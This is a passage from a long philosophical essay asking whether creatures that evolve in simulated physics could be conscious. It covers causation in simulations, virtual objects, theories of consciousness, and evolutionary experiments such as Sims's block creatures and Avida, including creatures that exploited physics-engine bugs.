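# Could creatures that evolve in a simulated world be conscious? Simulated physics, causation and minds

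## What is a simulated world, and what is being asked about its creatures?

A simulated world is a collection of things, such as particles, bodies or landscapes, whose behaviour a computer calculates moment by moment from rules that a programmer wrote. Scientists build such worlds to study storms, galaxies and epidemics. A programmer can also invent a world that models nothing real, with its own laws of motion, and add creatures that reproduce with small inherited changes. If the simulation runs long enough and the world is rich enough, the creatures might evolve brains. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether these creatures would be conscious. Some think they could see, fear and suffer much as animals do. Others think the computer would only hold a very detailed description of these experiences, and nobody would be having them.

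The dispute belongs partly to the philosophy of mind, which studies what it takes for a physical thing to have experiences, and partly to the philosophy of causation, because it is unclear whether a law that exists only in a program makes anything happen.

### State, update rule and host computer

The state of a simulated world at any moment is the list of the values of all its variables. The update rule is the part of the program that computes the next state from the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes how the program uses the state at time t to calculate the state at t+1, then uses that to calculate the state at t+2, and so on. The simulated system may be real or imaginary. The host computer is the physical machine that does the calculating.

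Take a world with one creature in it and one direction, up and down. Its state is two numbers: the creature's height, 20, and its velocity, 0. Gravity has the value 10, and each step covers 0.1 units of time (metres and seconds will do, though nothing depends on the units). The update rule has two lines:

new velocity = old velocity − gravity × time step

new height = old height + new velocity × time step

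On the first step, the velocity becomes 0 − 10 × 0.1 = −1.0, where the minus sign means downward, and the height becomes 20 − 1.0 × 0.1 = 19.9. The host computer then puts those numbers back into the same two lines. The last column of the table gives the height a body would have under continuous gravity of the same strength.

| Step | Velocity | Height | Height under continuous gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
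| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 19.9 | 19.95 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 19.4 | 19.55 |
| 20 | −20.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The creature falls faster and faster, although no line of the program contains the instruction "fall". Its acceleration follows a simulated law, meaning a pattern that holds among the things in this world because of the update rule. By step 20 the creature has fallen below height zero, because the programmer has not put in any ground. The world has floors, collisions and meals only if the update rule and the starting state produce them.

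The toy creature runs slightly ahead of the smooth fall because the rule moves it through each whole step at the speed it reaches only at the end of that step. The gap grows by 0.05 a step and reaches 1.0 by step 20; with a time step of 0.01 it would be 0.1 at the same moment. Breaking a continuous equation into steps gives an approximation of this sort. If the world is meant to model a stone falling on Earth, 19.9 is a small error, but in an invented world it is the creature's actual position. A physicist living there would find that a dropped body falls 0.05 × n × (n + 1) in n steps, and would have no reason to think that a smoother law was the true one.

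A world in which brains evolve would need an enormous number of variables instead of these two, and a much longer rule, but the loop would be the same. Much of the disagreement is about whether running such a loop at that scale can produce anything new.

### A closed world with someone in it

*Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), gave an early and clear description of a simulated world with a person living inside it. Moravec starts with a gamer in virtual-reality goggles, who still feels real pain when he bumps into a real object. A brain in a vat, wired to a simulated body in simulated surroundings, is less connected to the outside world, though chemical or electrical disturbances in the vat can still affect it. Simulations that do the same job then replace the parts of the brain until nothing biological remains. The person is now part of the program,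 which might run on a computer somewhere with no outward sign of the life inside it.

Events inside the simulation follow the program, which defines that world's laws of physics. Moravec thinks the inhabitant could work out some version of those laws by patient experiment, but could not discover the nature of the computer, or even that there is one. In the toy world, for example, a creature with a ruler and a clock could find the formula for falling bodies, but it could not learn by measuring heights whether the host computer stores 19.9 as an electrical charge or as a mark on a tape. It also could not notice if the operator stopped the machine for a year after step one, because the height at step two would still be 19.7 and the state would contain no record of the wait.

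Moravec concludes that the same world could run on an endless variety of machines, quickly, slowly or intermittently, and could move from one machine to another partway through, as long as the program runs correctly. This condition matters in practice because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changing the computer, programming language or compiler (the software that turns a program into machine instructions) can sometimes change a simulation's results. Two machines run the same world only if they produce the same succession of states.

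In this description Moravec assumes that the inhabitant has joys and pains. Later in the essay he defends this assumption with a much bolder doctrine, borrowed from Plato's view of numbers. According to this doctrine, the abstract relationships that make up a mind exist in their own right, and a brain or a computer is only a way of observing them. A reader can accept everything Moravec writes about the laws and the host computer without accepting this doctrine or believing that the inhabitant feels anything.

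### Simulated brains and plugged-in brains

Stories about simulated worlds often leave the brain out of the simulation. Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, has an ordinary biological brain, and the computer supplies only what that brain sees, hears and touches. The philosopher David Chalmers, in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, calls such a person a biosim and calls a simulation that includes biosims impure. In a pure simulation, the computer simulates every creature's brain, along with the rocks and the weather.

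Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who doubts that simulated brains would be conscious, has also suggested that some experiences would be hard to give a biosim, such as a hot shower or a skateboard crash. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, suggests the worry may be that the brain itself has to get warm and be jolted, and that signals representing warmth and motion are not enough. A pure simulation avoids this difficulty because the program can heat and shake the simulated brain along with the rest of the simulated body. The harder question is whether a simulated brain feels anything at all.

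Plugged-in brains are poor evidence about pure simulations. If Neo enjoys a simulated steak, that shows that a living brain can experience simulated surroundings, as the brains of virtual-reality users already do. It has no bearing on whether a waiter who is only part of the program enjoys anything.

Moravec's inhabitant ends up in a pure simulation that is also reductive. Programmers make such a simulation by breaking a known brain into parts and computing what the parts do. Creatures that evolve would instead live in an emergent simulation, whose program specifies only low-level laws and a starting state. Their bodies and brains would arise during the run.

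### Consciousness, and three views of what it needs

"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the same definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adding that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably feels like nothing to be a stone. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. For example, suppose that rocks fall in the toy world and that, after many generations, the creatures dodge them. An outsider can confirm the dodging by reading the stored heights and velocities, but can't tell from those numbers whether the creatures feel fear.

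The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what makes a state a pain or a desire is the role it plays in the system, whatever its internal make-up. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Nerve cells may play this role in people, while something quite different might play it in a Martian. So a functionalist would decide whether an evolved creature is in pain when a rock hits it by looking for a state in its simulated brain with those causes and effects.

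Seth distinguishes functionalism in general from computational functionalism, the claim that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. Someone can accept the general view but reject the computational one because they think the functional roles that matter depend on continuous electrical fields or exact timing, which a digital program can only approximate. Those who argue that creatures in a pure simulation could be conscious will normally rely on the computational version, because the host computer produces the creatures only by computing.

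Substrate independence is the claim that the same experiences could occur in systems made of different materials. If only nerve cells could support experience, the simulated creatures could not be conscious, whatever their brains were like. Writers more often assume substrate independence than argue for it. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the paper that set out the simulation argument, Nick Bostrom mentions that others have argued for the claim and takes it "as a given". He needs only a weaker version, that a computer would produce experiences if it copied the computational structure of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Creatures that evolved under different physical laws would not have copies of human brains, so accepting this version does not settle whether they could be conscious.

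Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility", meaning that some other materials might support experience and others might not. Computational functionalism, if true, would guarantee some substrate flexibility, since any material able to carry out the right computations would support experience. But substrate flexibility doesn't imply computational functionalism, because experience might be possible in several materials and still depend on something besides computation.

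The philosopher John Searle introduced the name "biological naturalism" for his view that conscious states are higher-level features of lower-level processes in the brain. Anil Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He emphasises what living things do, especially how cells continually rebuild their own material and maintain their own boundaries, and does not insist that they be made of carbon. A creature that evolves in a simulation might eat, heal and reproduce there. A biological naturalist will ask whether these processes actually take place in the computer or whether it only represents them, as a weather program represents a storm without producing any rain.

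Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, and consciousness needs one of those properties, then whether an evolved creature is alive matters less than whether a computation can have that property.

Neither camp claims to have proved its view. Chalmers favours functionalism but accepts that biological views are serious possibilities, while Seth writes that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but do not disprove it.

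### Three separate questions

"Are the creatures real?" is too broad to answer usefully because it combines three questions. The first is about causation. When the toy creature's height goes from 20 to 19.9, does simulated gravity cause the change, or do the host computer's circuits cause all of it, with "gravity" just a name for a line of code? The second is whether the simulated laws would shape the bodies and minds of creatures that evolved under them, so that a world with gravity at 10 produced different animals from a world with gravity at 1. The third is whether those animals would have experiences, meaning that there would be something it is like to be one of them.

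Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. A biological naturalist may agree that strong simulated gravity would favour thick legs and a wariness of ledges, but deny that any creature ever felt afraid of falling. Someone else might copy a human brain into the toy world and claim that the copy is conscious, even though life on Earth, not simulated gravity, would have shaped its mind. A third person might hold that only the computer's circuits cause anything, but that circuits working in the right pattern are enough for experience.

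They are not wholly independent, though. Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects. If the states of a simulated brain cause nothing, and neither do the states of the circuits that stand in for them, then nothing in the machine plays the role of pain, and by the functionalists' definition the creature is not in pain. Their case for conscious creatures therefore depends on whether any of these states cause anything.

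## Does simulated gravity cause anything?

Suppose the programmer changes gravity in the toy world from 10 to 5 and restarts the run. The first step now gives a velocity of −0.5 and a height of 19.95, instead of −1.0 and 19.9. At step 20, the creature is at 9.5 instead of −1.0, and it does not pass zero until step 28. We would naturally say that weaker gravity pulls the creature down more slowly, but a sceptic will answer that the host computer is only doing different sums.

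### Changing one thing at a time

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward bases his interventionist account of causation on what experimenters do. On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets X from outside and can affect Y only through X. A barometer needle usually falls before a storm, but the needle doesn't cause the storm, because pushing it down wouldn't bring one.

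A programmer can do this more cleanly than any laboratory, because she can overwrite one number without changing the others. She could give the creature a shadow whose width the program calculates from the creature's height. The shadow would change steadily during the fall, and anyone watching it could predict the landing. But if she overwrites the shadow's width, the creature falls exactly as before, because neither line of the update rule uses it. If she instead sets the velocity to zero at the end of step 3, the next height is 19.3 instead of 19.0. So velocity is a cause of the creature's later height and the shadow is not, although both change as the height changes.

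Suppose the simulated world also has ground, and the creature has a mass of 2 and legs that can push with a force of 15. Holding a body up takes a force equal to its mass times gravity. At gravity 10 the creature needs a force of 20, so it collapses. At gravity 5 it needs only 10 and can stand. The strongest gravity it can stand in is 7.5. Mass matters for standing but not for free fall, because the two lines for falling don't include it. The creature could discover for itself that mass matters. If its mass of 2 includes a load of 0.5 on its back, dropping the load reduces the force it needs at gravity 10 to 15, which is just within its strength, so it can get up.

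The first experiment doesn't quite fit Woodward's account, in which interventions change the values of variables and leave the laws in place. The 10 is a constant in the update rule, not part of the world's state, so halving it changes the law. A slightly richer program avoids this problem by calculating the pull on the creature from the mass of a simulated planet. Halving the planet's mass while keeping its size the same then halves the pull without changing the law that connects them. This is also closer to what people mean when they say that gravity made a cup fall, which is that the Earth pulled it with a strength given by the law of gravity.

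These experiments separate a running simulation from a story or a recording. If a novelist weakens gravity in chapter one, she still has to decide whether her hero can stand up in chapter two. Suppose the programmer saves all the heights from a finished run and plays them back. The screen shows the same fall, but if she changes the height at step 3 from 19.4 to 25, the next height in the recording is still 19.0, whereas in a live run it would be 24.6.

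Interventions on the simulation don't settle what its numbers represent. Someone could read the height as the savings in a bank account and the velocity as the rate at which the owner spends them. The account starts with 20 coins and loses 0.1 in the first week, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Every intervention has the same result on this reading. Woodward's test therefore supports the claim that one quantity in the machine makes a difference to another, but we need a further argument to show that the first quantity counts as gravity.

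### Virtual objects as digital objects

Chalmers supplies such an argument by saying what simulated things are. He calls them "virtual objects", a term that covers both the creature in the toy world and a sword in a video game. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), he defends virtual digitalism, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects, against virtual fictionalism, the view that they are fictional. He explains in *Le virtuel et le réel*, the French translation of the same lectures, that a fictionalist gives a virtual object roughly the status of Gandalf, who exists only in the story.

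He first argued this for a perfect and permanent simulation like the Matrix. He thinks that if we live in one, tables still exist and are made of bits. The lectures extend the claim to ordinary virtual reality, and his book *Reality+* (2022) defends both claims. One of its slogans is "What happens in VR really happens", which Champagne (2024) quotes to dispute it.

The main argument, which Fraser (2024) lays out in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, is about causes. Virtual objects have certain causal powers, such as the power to affect one another and to affect users. Only digital objects have those powers, so virtual objects are digital objects.

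The simplest digital object is a bit, usually a transistor with a high or low voltage. An array of bits makes a data structure. In the toy world, the creature would be a data structure with two entries, its height and its velocity. If a collision between two creatures sends one of them flying, the physical causes are their data structures and the rest of the machinery that reads and rewrites them.

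A fictionalist will not accept the argument's first premise, that virtual objects have causal powers. Gandalf defeats the Balrog in the book, but nobody looks for a real object that has his powers. Chalmers thinks his argument has some force even if virtual objects only seem to have powers, because it would explain why they seem to. That conclusion is weaker, though. The interventions support him better than the appearance does, because changing a number in the creature's record really changes what happens next, unlike changing a sentence about Gandalf.

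### Beisbart's galaxies

Most of this debate concerns people wearing headsets. A world in which creatures evolve may have no users, and in that respect it is closer to the simulations that scientists run. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, raises that comparison as an objection.

Beisbart's example is the growth of structure in the universe. Cosmologists fill a simulated space almost evenly with particles of dark matter and let them attract one another. Small irregularities grow into large clumps, which the cosmologists call galaxies. The program outputs lists of positions. Beisbart argues that if a virtual cat is a real digital object, so is a simulated galaxy. Nobody wears a headset to look at the galaxy, but someone could turn the same numbers into pictures for one. The scientists usually cannot interfere once the run has begun, but Chalmers's causal argument doesn't depend on interference.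 A program also handles invisible quarks, and the agents in some economic models that have only a location and a few preferences, in the same way as it handles cats.

Beisbart thinks that accepting virtual objects as real means believing in far too many things. Simulations are full of particles without size and levers without mass. Other things being equal, a theory that posits fewer things is better, and the hardware is enough to explain everything on the screen. It is also unclear which calculations would contain virtual objects. A computer can estimate an area by picking random points and counting how many land inside it. One could describe this as a simulation of someone throwing pebbles, although most users don't. If the machine contains virtual pebbles, then anyone can create more objects just by describing a calculation differently. If it contains none because nobody thinks of the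 calculation that way, then the existence of virtual objects depends on the user's point of view, which is odd for something supposed to be real.

Beisbart's alternative comes from the philosophy of scientific models. Physicists often study an imagined system, such as a set of point masses, to learn about a real one. Beisbart thinks simulated galaxies belong to such an imagined system, a fictional model, and the computer produces descriptions of it. He compares this with a game, described by the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which children treat tree stumps as bears. If there are about thirty stumps, the game has about thirty bears. The stumps determine what is true in the game, even though the wood contains no bears. In the same way, images on a screen or processes in the hardware can determine what is true of the simulated galaxies.

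Beisbart also doubts that anyone can find the creature in the machine. Programs are abstract sets of instructions and cause nothing, so Chalmers needs something physical to identify with the creature. But an ordinary computer has a few processors that handle every object in turn, and none is reserved for a single creature. One can at most point to certain aspects of the hardware's state, and Beisbart thinks it is a kind of category mistake to call an aspect of a state an object.

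In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers (2020) replies to Beisbart and several other critics, and maintains that virtual objects are digital. Much of the reply concerns what data structures are. He means physical data structures, and Fraser reports that he allows different parts of the hardware to hold the same one at different times. Similarly, a water wave or a tornado persists while the water or air that makes it up changes. Beisbart's galaxy is similar, since it gains and loses particles over time.

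This deals fairly well with the complaint that data structures are too abstract to cause anything, and it weakens the complaint about numbers. Computer scientists already use data structures to explain what machines do, so anyone who accepts them adds no new object to the world by calling one a simulated galaxy. Beisbart's pebble example is harder to answer. We can't tell from the hardware whether it is simulating pebble throws or measuring an area, just as we can't tell whether the toy program is about a fall or a bank account.

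Fraser argues that virtual objects rest on the states of a computer but also depend partly on social facts. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario grows taller when he collects a mushroom. Fraser asks us to suppose that the program swaps one data structure for a separate one at that moment. Players still think there is one Mario, because the game's story has him growing. With a different story, they would think that a taller twin had replaced him. Ludlow goes further in *The Social Furniture of Virtual Worlds* (2020), arguing that data structures are themselves social objects. Chalmers accepts that users' minds help make some virtual things, such as virtual money, what they are.

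A closed world has no players to supply a story. If the toy creature's record at one step comes from its record at the step before, that is a reason to count one creature, regardless of what anyone outside thinks. Ludlow's stronger claim would make even this creature depend on human practices. A creature whose ancestors evolved over a million simulated generations would then depend on our conventions about storing data for its existence, and it would be unclear what should happen to it if everyone forgot those conventions while the machine kept running.

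Fictionalism has its own difficulty with a virtual world that no one is watching. Fraser points out that such a world can have definite facts that no one is in a position to find out, for instance when a player has switched off the monitor. Processes in the hardware can settle those facts where images on a screen can't, and Beisbart allows for a version of fictionalism in which they do. But once the hardware settles every fact about the creature, including what it would have done at gravity 5, the fictionalist agrees with Chalmers about nearly everything that happens in the machine, though they still disagree about whether any of it is a creature.

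### Virtual mass and virtual redness

The data structure for a creature of mass 2 does not have a mass of 2, and the data structure for a virtual apple is not red. In *Virtual properties*, Declos explains how Chalmers can still hold that the apple and its data structure are identical, even though identical things must have all the same properties. Chalmers says the apple is virtually red, not red in the ordinary sense. This means that it produces reddish experiences under the normal conditions for virtual reality, with a working headset. The data structure produces those experiences too, so it is also virtually red.

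This definition doesn't help in a world without headsets. One could say that the apple would look red to someone outside who put a headset on. Or one could say that virtual colours must do in their world what colours do in ours. But then, as Beisbart observes, they would have to produce impressions in virtual people, which they can do only if virtual people are conscious. It would therefore be circular to use this second kind of colour to show that the creatures see anything.

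Mass is easier, because a body can be heavy without anyone feeling anything. Declos notes that Chalmers also defines some properties by what they do, without mentioning experience, such as space (whatever mediates motion and interaction) and solidity (resistance to penetration). Similarly, a creature has a virtual mass of 2 if holding it up takes a force of 20 at gravity 10 and a force of 10 at gravity 5, and the rest of its behaviour fits that mass too. The interventions measured mass in this sense. This definition also partly answers the bank-account reading, because an account would have to behave in many strange ways to match a mass in a world with ledges, legs, orbits and tides. It can't rule out such a reading completely, since someone can always rename everything at once.

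Critics complain that the theory needs too many properties. Chalmers holds that every property X has a corresponding property, virtual X. Declos, who defends the theory, considers whether this rule can really cover being an apple, being a primary colour, or killing and loving. The rule seems to cover pain as well. But Chalmers thinks that a virtual library is a library while a virtual kitten is probably not a kitten, so the fact that a creature is virtually in pain doesn't yet settle whether it is in pain.

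In *Virtual Reality*, Juul (2019) says that Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real one if it has the right organisation, because it then really calculates. Juul objects that virtual worlds always copy their originals selectively. This is a good point about a virtual car, but it is weaker for an invented world, where a creature isn't a copy of anything. The question is whether a simulation with the right organisation would have real pain, as it would be a real calculator, or whether pain requires more than that, as being a real kitten does. Functionalists and biological naturalists disagree about this for reasons that have little to do with virtual properties.

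### If the transistors do everything

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, developed an argument against the view that mental states are distinct from physical states and yet cause physical events. Applied to the toy world, the argument seems to show that simulated gravity causes nothing. When the height changes from 20 to 19.9, some transistors change their voltages. The earlier voltages, together with the wiring and the power supply, were enough to cause that change. If simulated gravity is distinct from these, then either it contributes nothing or every step has two complete causes, one electrical and one gravitational, which happen to agree each time. The second option is hard to believe, so the argument concludes that the transistors do all the causing.

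The usual reply to Kim's argument is that it proves too much. Hearts consist of atoms, and the atoms' earlier states, together with any outside influences, are enough to bring about their later ones. If having a sufficient lower-level cause stops simulated gravity from causing anything, it should also stop hearts from pumping blood and acids from dissolving metal, which very few people would accept.

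Kim did not think he had to. He argued that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has. No single heart cell can pump blood round a body, so the heart's power to do so does not duplicate the power of any cell. Where a property consists in playing a certain role, he was also willing to identify each instance of it with whatever plays that role on that occasion, so that there is only one cause, described in two ways. A defender of simulated gravity can likewise say that, on this run, gravity's being 10 is a certain pattern of charge in the memory, connected as it is to the circuits that add and multiply, and so causes whatever that pattern causes.

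A drawback of this answer is that simulated gravity would cause the fall on every computer but would not be the same kind of cause on each. On a machine that used paper tape, a gravity value of 10 would be a row of holes, with the causal powers of holes in tape. When Moravec's simulated world moves from one computer to another, its laws stay the same, but different physical parts do the causing.

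Interventionists can also answer by asking what would have had to be different for the creature to stand. Moving the gravity value of 10 to another part of the memory changes many voltages, but the creature still collapses. It would have stood under any of the vast number of voltage patterns that store a value of 7.5 or less. The full list of voltages therefore includes many details that made no difference, while "gravity was above 7.5" gives only the one that did. Similarly, "the artery was blocked" explains a heart attack better than the position of every atom in the patient.

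The comparison with chemistry answers the exclusion argument, but it doesn't show that simulated gravity is on a par with chemistry. Sodium reacts with water without anyone having to agree on a convention. Beisbart, drawing on work by Barberousse and colleagues, describes the link between the hardware and the simulated scene as semantic, meaning that people treat certain physical processes as calculations about certain things. I think this worry applies most strongly to the names, such as "10" and "gravity". Convention may determine that a pattern of voltages means 10 and that the 10 means gravity, but it doesn't determine which voltages come next when somebody changes that pattern.

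### The update rule as a law of nature

Philosophers disagree about what laws of nature are, and whether the update rule counts as a law depends on which account one accepts. David Lewis held that the world is fundamentally a vast pattern of particular facts, and that nothing further makes the facts fall into that pattern. On his view, the laws are the generalisations in whichever true summary of the facts best combines simplicity and informativeness.

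The two lines of the update rule briefly summarize the toy world's whole history, which is every height and velocity from the first step to the last. It may also be true that no creature is ever higher than 20, but that depends on where the creatures start. If one started at 30, it would be false, but the rule for falling would still hold. If Lewis's test applies to this history alone, simulated gravity is as much a law as any other.

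But Lewis meant the test for the entire world, including the computer. In a summary of everything, the toy world's heights are a few voltages in one machine, and the two lines would not be among the basic laws. He also wanted the summary written in terms of fundamental properties, and simulated height isn't one. A follower of Lewis who wants laws of biology already has to relax these demands and accept the best summary of each science's own subject, and would have to do the same to count simulated gravity as a law.

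David Armstrong thought that a law must do more than summarise a pattern. He held that a law is a relation between properties, in which having one property makes it necessary to have another, and that this relation explains why the pattern holds. At first sight, the update rule fits this view well. It exists apart from the succession of heights, and the heights are as they are because of it. Lewis complained that calling a relation "necessitation" does not explain how it necessitates anything. In the toy world, we can inspect the computer to see how the rule produces the heights.

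Electronics, however, produce the patterns in the simulated world. The program does nothing until a machine runs it, and the machine works according to the laws of physics. If Armstrong is right about those laws, they govern the voltages, and simulated gravity holds because engineers arranged the voltages in a certain way. Simulated gravity therefore governs the creature only indirectly. A creature that agreed with Armstrong about its own world would be right that something beyond the pattern of events accounts for the pattern, but wrong to think that simulated height and velocity themselves necessitate it.

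### Where the two kinds of gravity differ

Simulated objects interact through a processor, so the causal structure in the hardware differs from the one in the simulated world. Imagine that one creature moving at a speed of 3 hits another of equal mass that is standing still, and that the program makes them exchange speeds. In the simulated world, the first creature pushes the second. In the hardware, a processor reads both records, calculates the new speeds, and writes 0 in one and 3 in the other, without either record pushing the other. *Illusionism about virtual causation* (2024) relies on a mismatch of this general kind. It argues that virtual causation is an illusion because the causal structure that virtual objects appear to have does not map onto the causal structure of what happens in the computer.

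An interventionist need not accept the last step. If the programmer changes the first creature's speed from 3 to 1 just before the collision, the second creature leaves with a speed of 1. Its motion depends on the first creature's motion, even though the dependence runs through a processor. Someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect by direct contact, or by transferring energy or momentum, will say that only the electrical events are linked in this way. The two views disagree about whether causation requires dependence or a physical link of this kind. Whether a mind needs the stricter kind of causation is partly a question about hardware.

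A programmer can also edit simulated gravity. Suppose she halves it after step 10, when the creature is at 14.5 and falling at 10. Its next height is then 13.45 instead of 13.4. A physicist in that world would find that falling bodies had gained 1.0 in speed at every step and then, for no reason she could discover, began to gain 0.5. On Lewis's view, the best summary of her world now has to mention step 10. Physicists have never found anyone editing our gravity in this way. That is a real difference between the two cases, but it concerns how secure the law is. The creature still fell as it did because gravity was 10 before the edit and 5 after it.

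Finally, simulated mass attracts nothing outside the program. If the programmer raises the planet's mass a billion times, the creature hits the ground almost at once, but the computer gets no heavier. The change can still affect the room by altering the picture on the monitor or the amount of electricity the processor uses, but it does so through a pattern of voltages, not gravitational attraction. The toy world therefore has no gravity in the physicist's sense. A functionalist requires only that the states of a simulated brain affect one another and the body they steer, and they could do that even though the brain's mass attracts nothing outside the program.

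## Would simulated physics shape evolved minds as real physics shaped ours?

If simulated gravity affects which creatures can stand, it should also affect which leave offspring. At gravity 10, the toy creature whose legs push with a force of 15 collapses, while a mutant with a force of 25 gets up and reaches the food. After enough generations, strong legs should be common in that world, whereas at gravity 5 they would waste material.

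Researchers have evolved creatures in simulated physics since the 1990s, and the creatures' bodies evolve to suit the simulated laws. These experiments are weaker evidence about minds, because the creatures' nervous systems have been very simple.

### Bodies for water and bodies for land

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of jointed rectangular blocks. Each creature's genome described its body and the small network of sensors, processing units and simulated muscles that moved it. A typical population had 300 members. The program tested each one, kept the best fifth, and refilled the population with mutated or recombined copies of the survivors. It repeated this for 50 to 100 generations.

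For some runs Sims turned gravity off and made the surroundings resist motion, as water does. For others he turned gravity on and added ground with friction. In both cases a creature's score depended on its speed. The water runs produced paddlers with flippers and long snakes that wound from side to side. The land runs produced creatures that hobbled, hopped or crept like inchworms. Sims then put an evolved water snake on land, and its descendants evolved to crawl. This is close to an intervention on the laws themselves, since the water and land lineages shared an ancestor but lived under different physics.

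In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) kept the physical laws the same but varied the terrain. Their creatures had a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. One group lived on flat ground and another on hills, steps and rubble. A third had to push a box to a target across the same rough terrain. Each newborn inherited only its parent's body, with a mutation. Its neural network started with random settings, and it had 5 million steps of practice to learn to move. The program then repeatedly drew four creatures at random and let the best performer reproduce.

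Rough ground produced longer, lower bodies than flat ground, and the box-pushers evolved forward-reaching arms, some like pincers. Gupta and colleagues then took the best bodies from each environment and trained them on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope. The box-pushers' bodies did better than the flat-ground bodies on seven of them. When training was cut to a fifth, the bodies from both rough environments did better than the flat-ground bodies on all eight. Every network started from scratch, so the advantage must have come from the bodies.

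Within about ten generations, creatures also learned to reach a fixed standard in half the time, although the program selected only for performance at the end of training. This happened on flat ground too, so harder terrain can't explain it. Gupta and colleagues think that stable, energy-efficient bodies perform better after training and are also easier to learn to control. They present the result as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that early generations learn slowly comes more and more easily to their descendants. In these runs, however, the creatures inherited bodies that were easier to control but no part of a brain.

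### Abilities that need stepping stones

A world's rules also affect which abilities can evolve. The best-known evidence comes from Avida, a system whose organisms are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. They have no bodies and are not subject to gravity. They compete for the processing time they need to run their instructions and so reproduce.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave extra processing time to organisms that performed any of nine logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The organisms had only one logical instruction, "nand", and EQU requires at least five uses of it, together with other instructions in the right places. The ancestor could copy itself but perform none of the functions.

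EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations went through more genomes on average. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations where one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so no single simpler function was essential. In the population they studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it in the organism that performed EQU, the organism lost that ability.

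If a simulated world gave no advantage to a patch of skin that was slightly sensitive to light, eyes might never evolve there, however useful a finished eye would be. Similarly, brains would probably evolve only if their early stages gave some advantage.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what to reward. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated worlds with no such reward. The largest are grids of more than a million cells, with over 60,000 agents that must gather water, energy and biomass. An agent that collects enough can produce a copy of itself with a slightly different neural network. In one run, all the agents that started on dry land soon died for lack of water, while those in the water multiplied. Agents with a compass later evolved to make long trips inland for food, and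 agents with vision became better at foraging and at attacking others, whose resources they could then eat. These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds.

This is among the best recent evidence that simple nervous systems can adapt to a simulated world without anyone setting them a goal. The evidence is limited, though, because the body plan never changes and the experimenters decide which senses an agent has. Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their complexity. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), researchers still don't fully agree on how to define this, which makes it hard to judge how close any simulated world has come to it.

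### Creatures that live off errors in the physics

Simulated creatures often evolve in ways their programmers did not want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from the researchers involved. In some, the scoring was at fault. When Sims first scored land creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, tall, rigid ones evolved that just fell over. A real tower would fall too, so these creatures broke no law of physics.

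Other cases depended on errors in the physics code. Sims's first swimming simulation calculated motion in simple steps, and the errors grew when things moved fast. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water. In the jumping runs, a creature that knocked two of its corners together in a certain way set off a fault in the collision code, which threw it into the air. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of outtakes with cheats like these.

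The toy world can show where the extra energy comes from. Suppose its ground, at height 0, acts like a stiff spring. At each step, the program gives any body below the surface an upward acceleration of 400 times its depth. With a time step of 0.1, a body dropped from 0.15 is at 0.05 after one step and at −0.15 after two, because the program moves it the whole distance before checking for ground again. The spring then accelerates the body upward at 60 while gravity accelerates it downward at 10, so it leaves the ground at a speed of 3.0 and rises to 0.45, three times the height it fell from. With a time step of 0.01, the spring starts to act when the body has barely entered the ground, and the body bounces back to about 0.15.

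Something similar happened when Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have very few cells. Between steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the force that pushed them out made the creatures vibrate and drift along quickly. The team raised the minimum size, adjusted the time steps and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

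In each case, the update rule the computer ran differed from the law the programmer had intended, and selection favoured whatever worked under the rule as run. Whether that rule was a good model of water or soil made no difference. These cases therefore support the claim that simulated laws shape the creatures that live under them.

Sims wanted his creatures to move as real ones might, so he fixed the bugs in his simulation, and other ways of moving evolved. An invented world need not match ours, so its physics would have nothing to fix. Brains that evolved there on ground as springy as the toy world's would presumably come to expect things to bounce, and our intuitions about falling objects would mislead them.

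### Copying that nobody programmed

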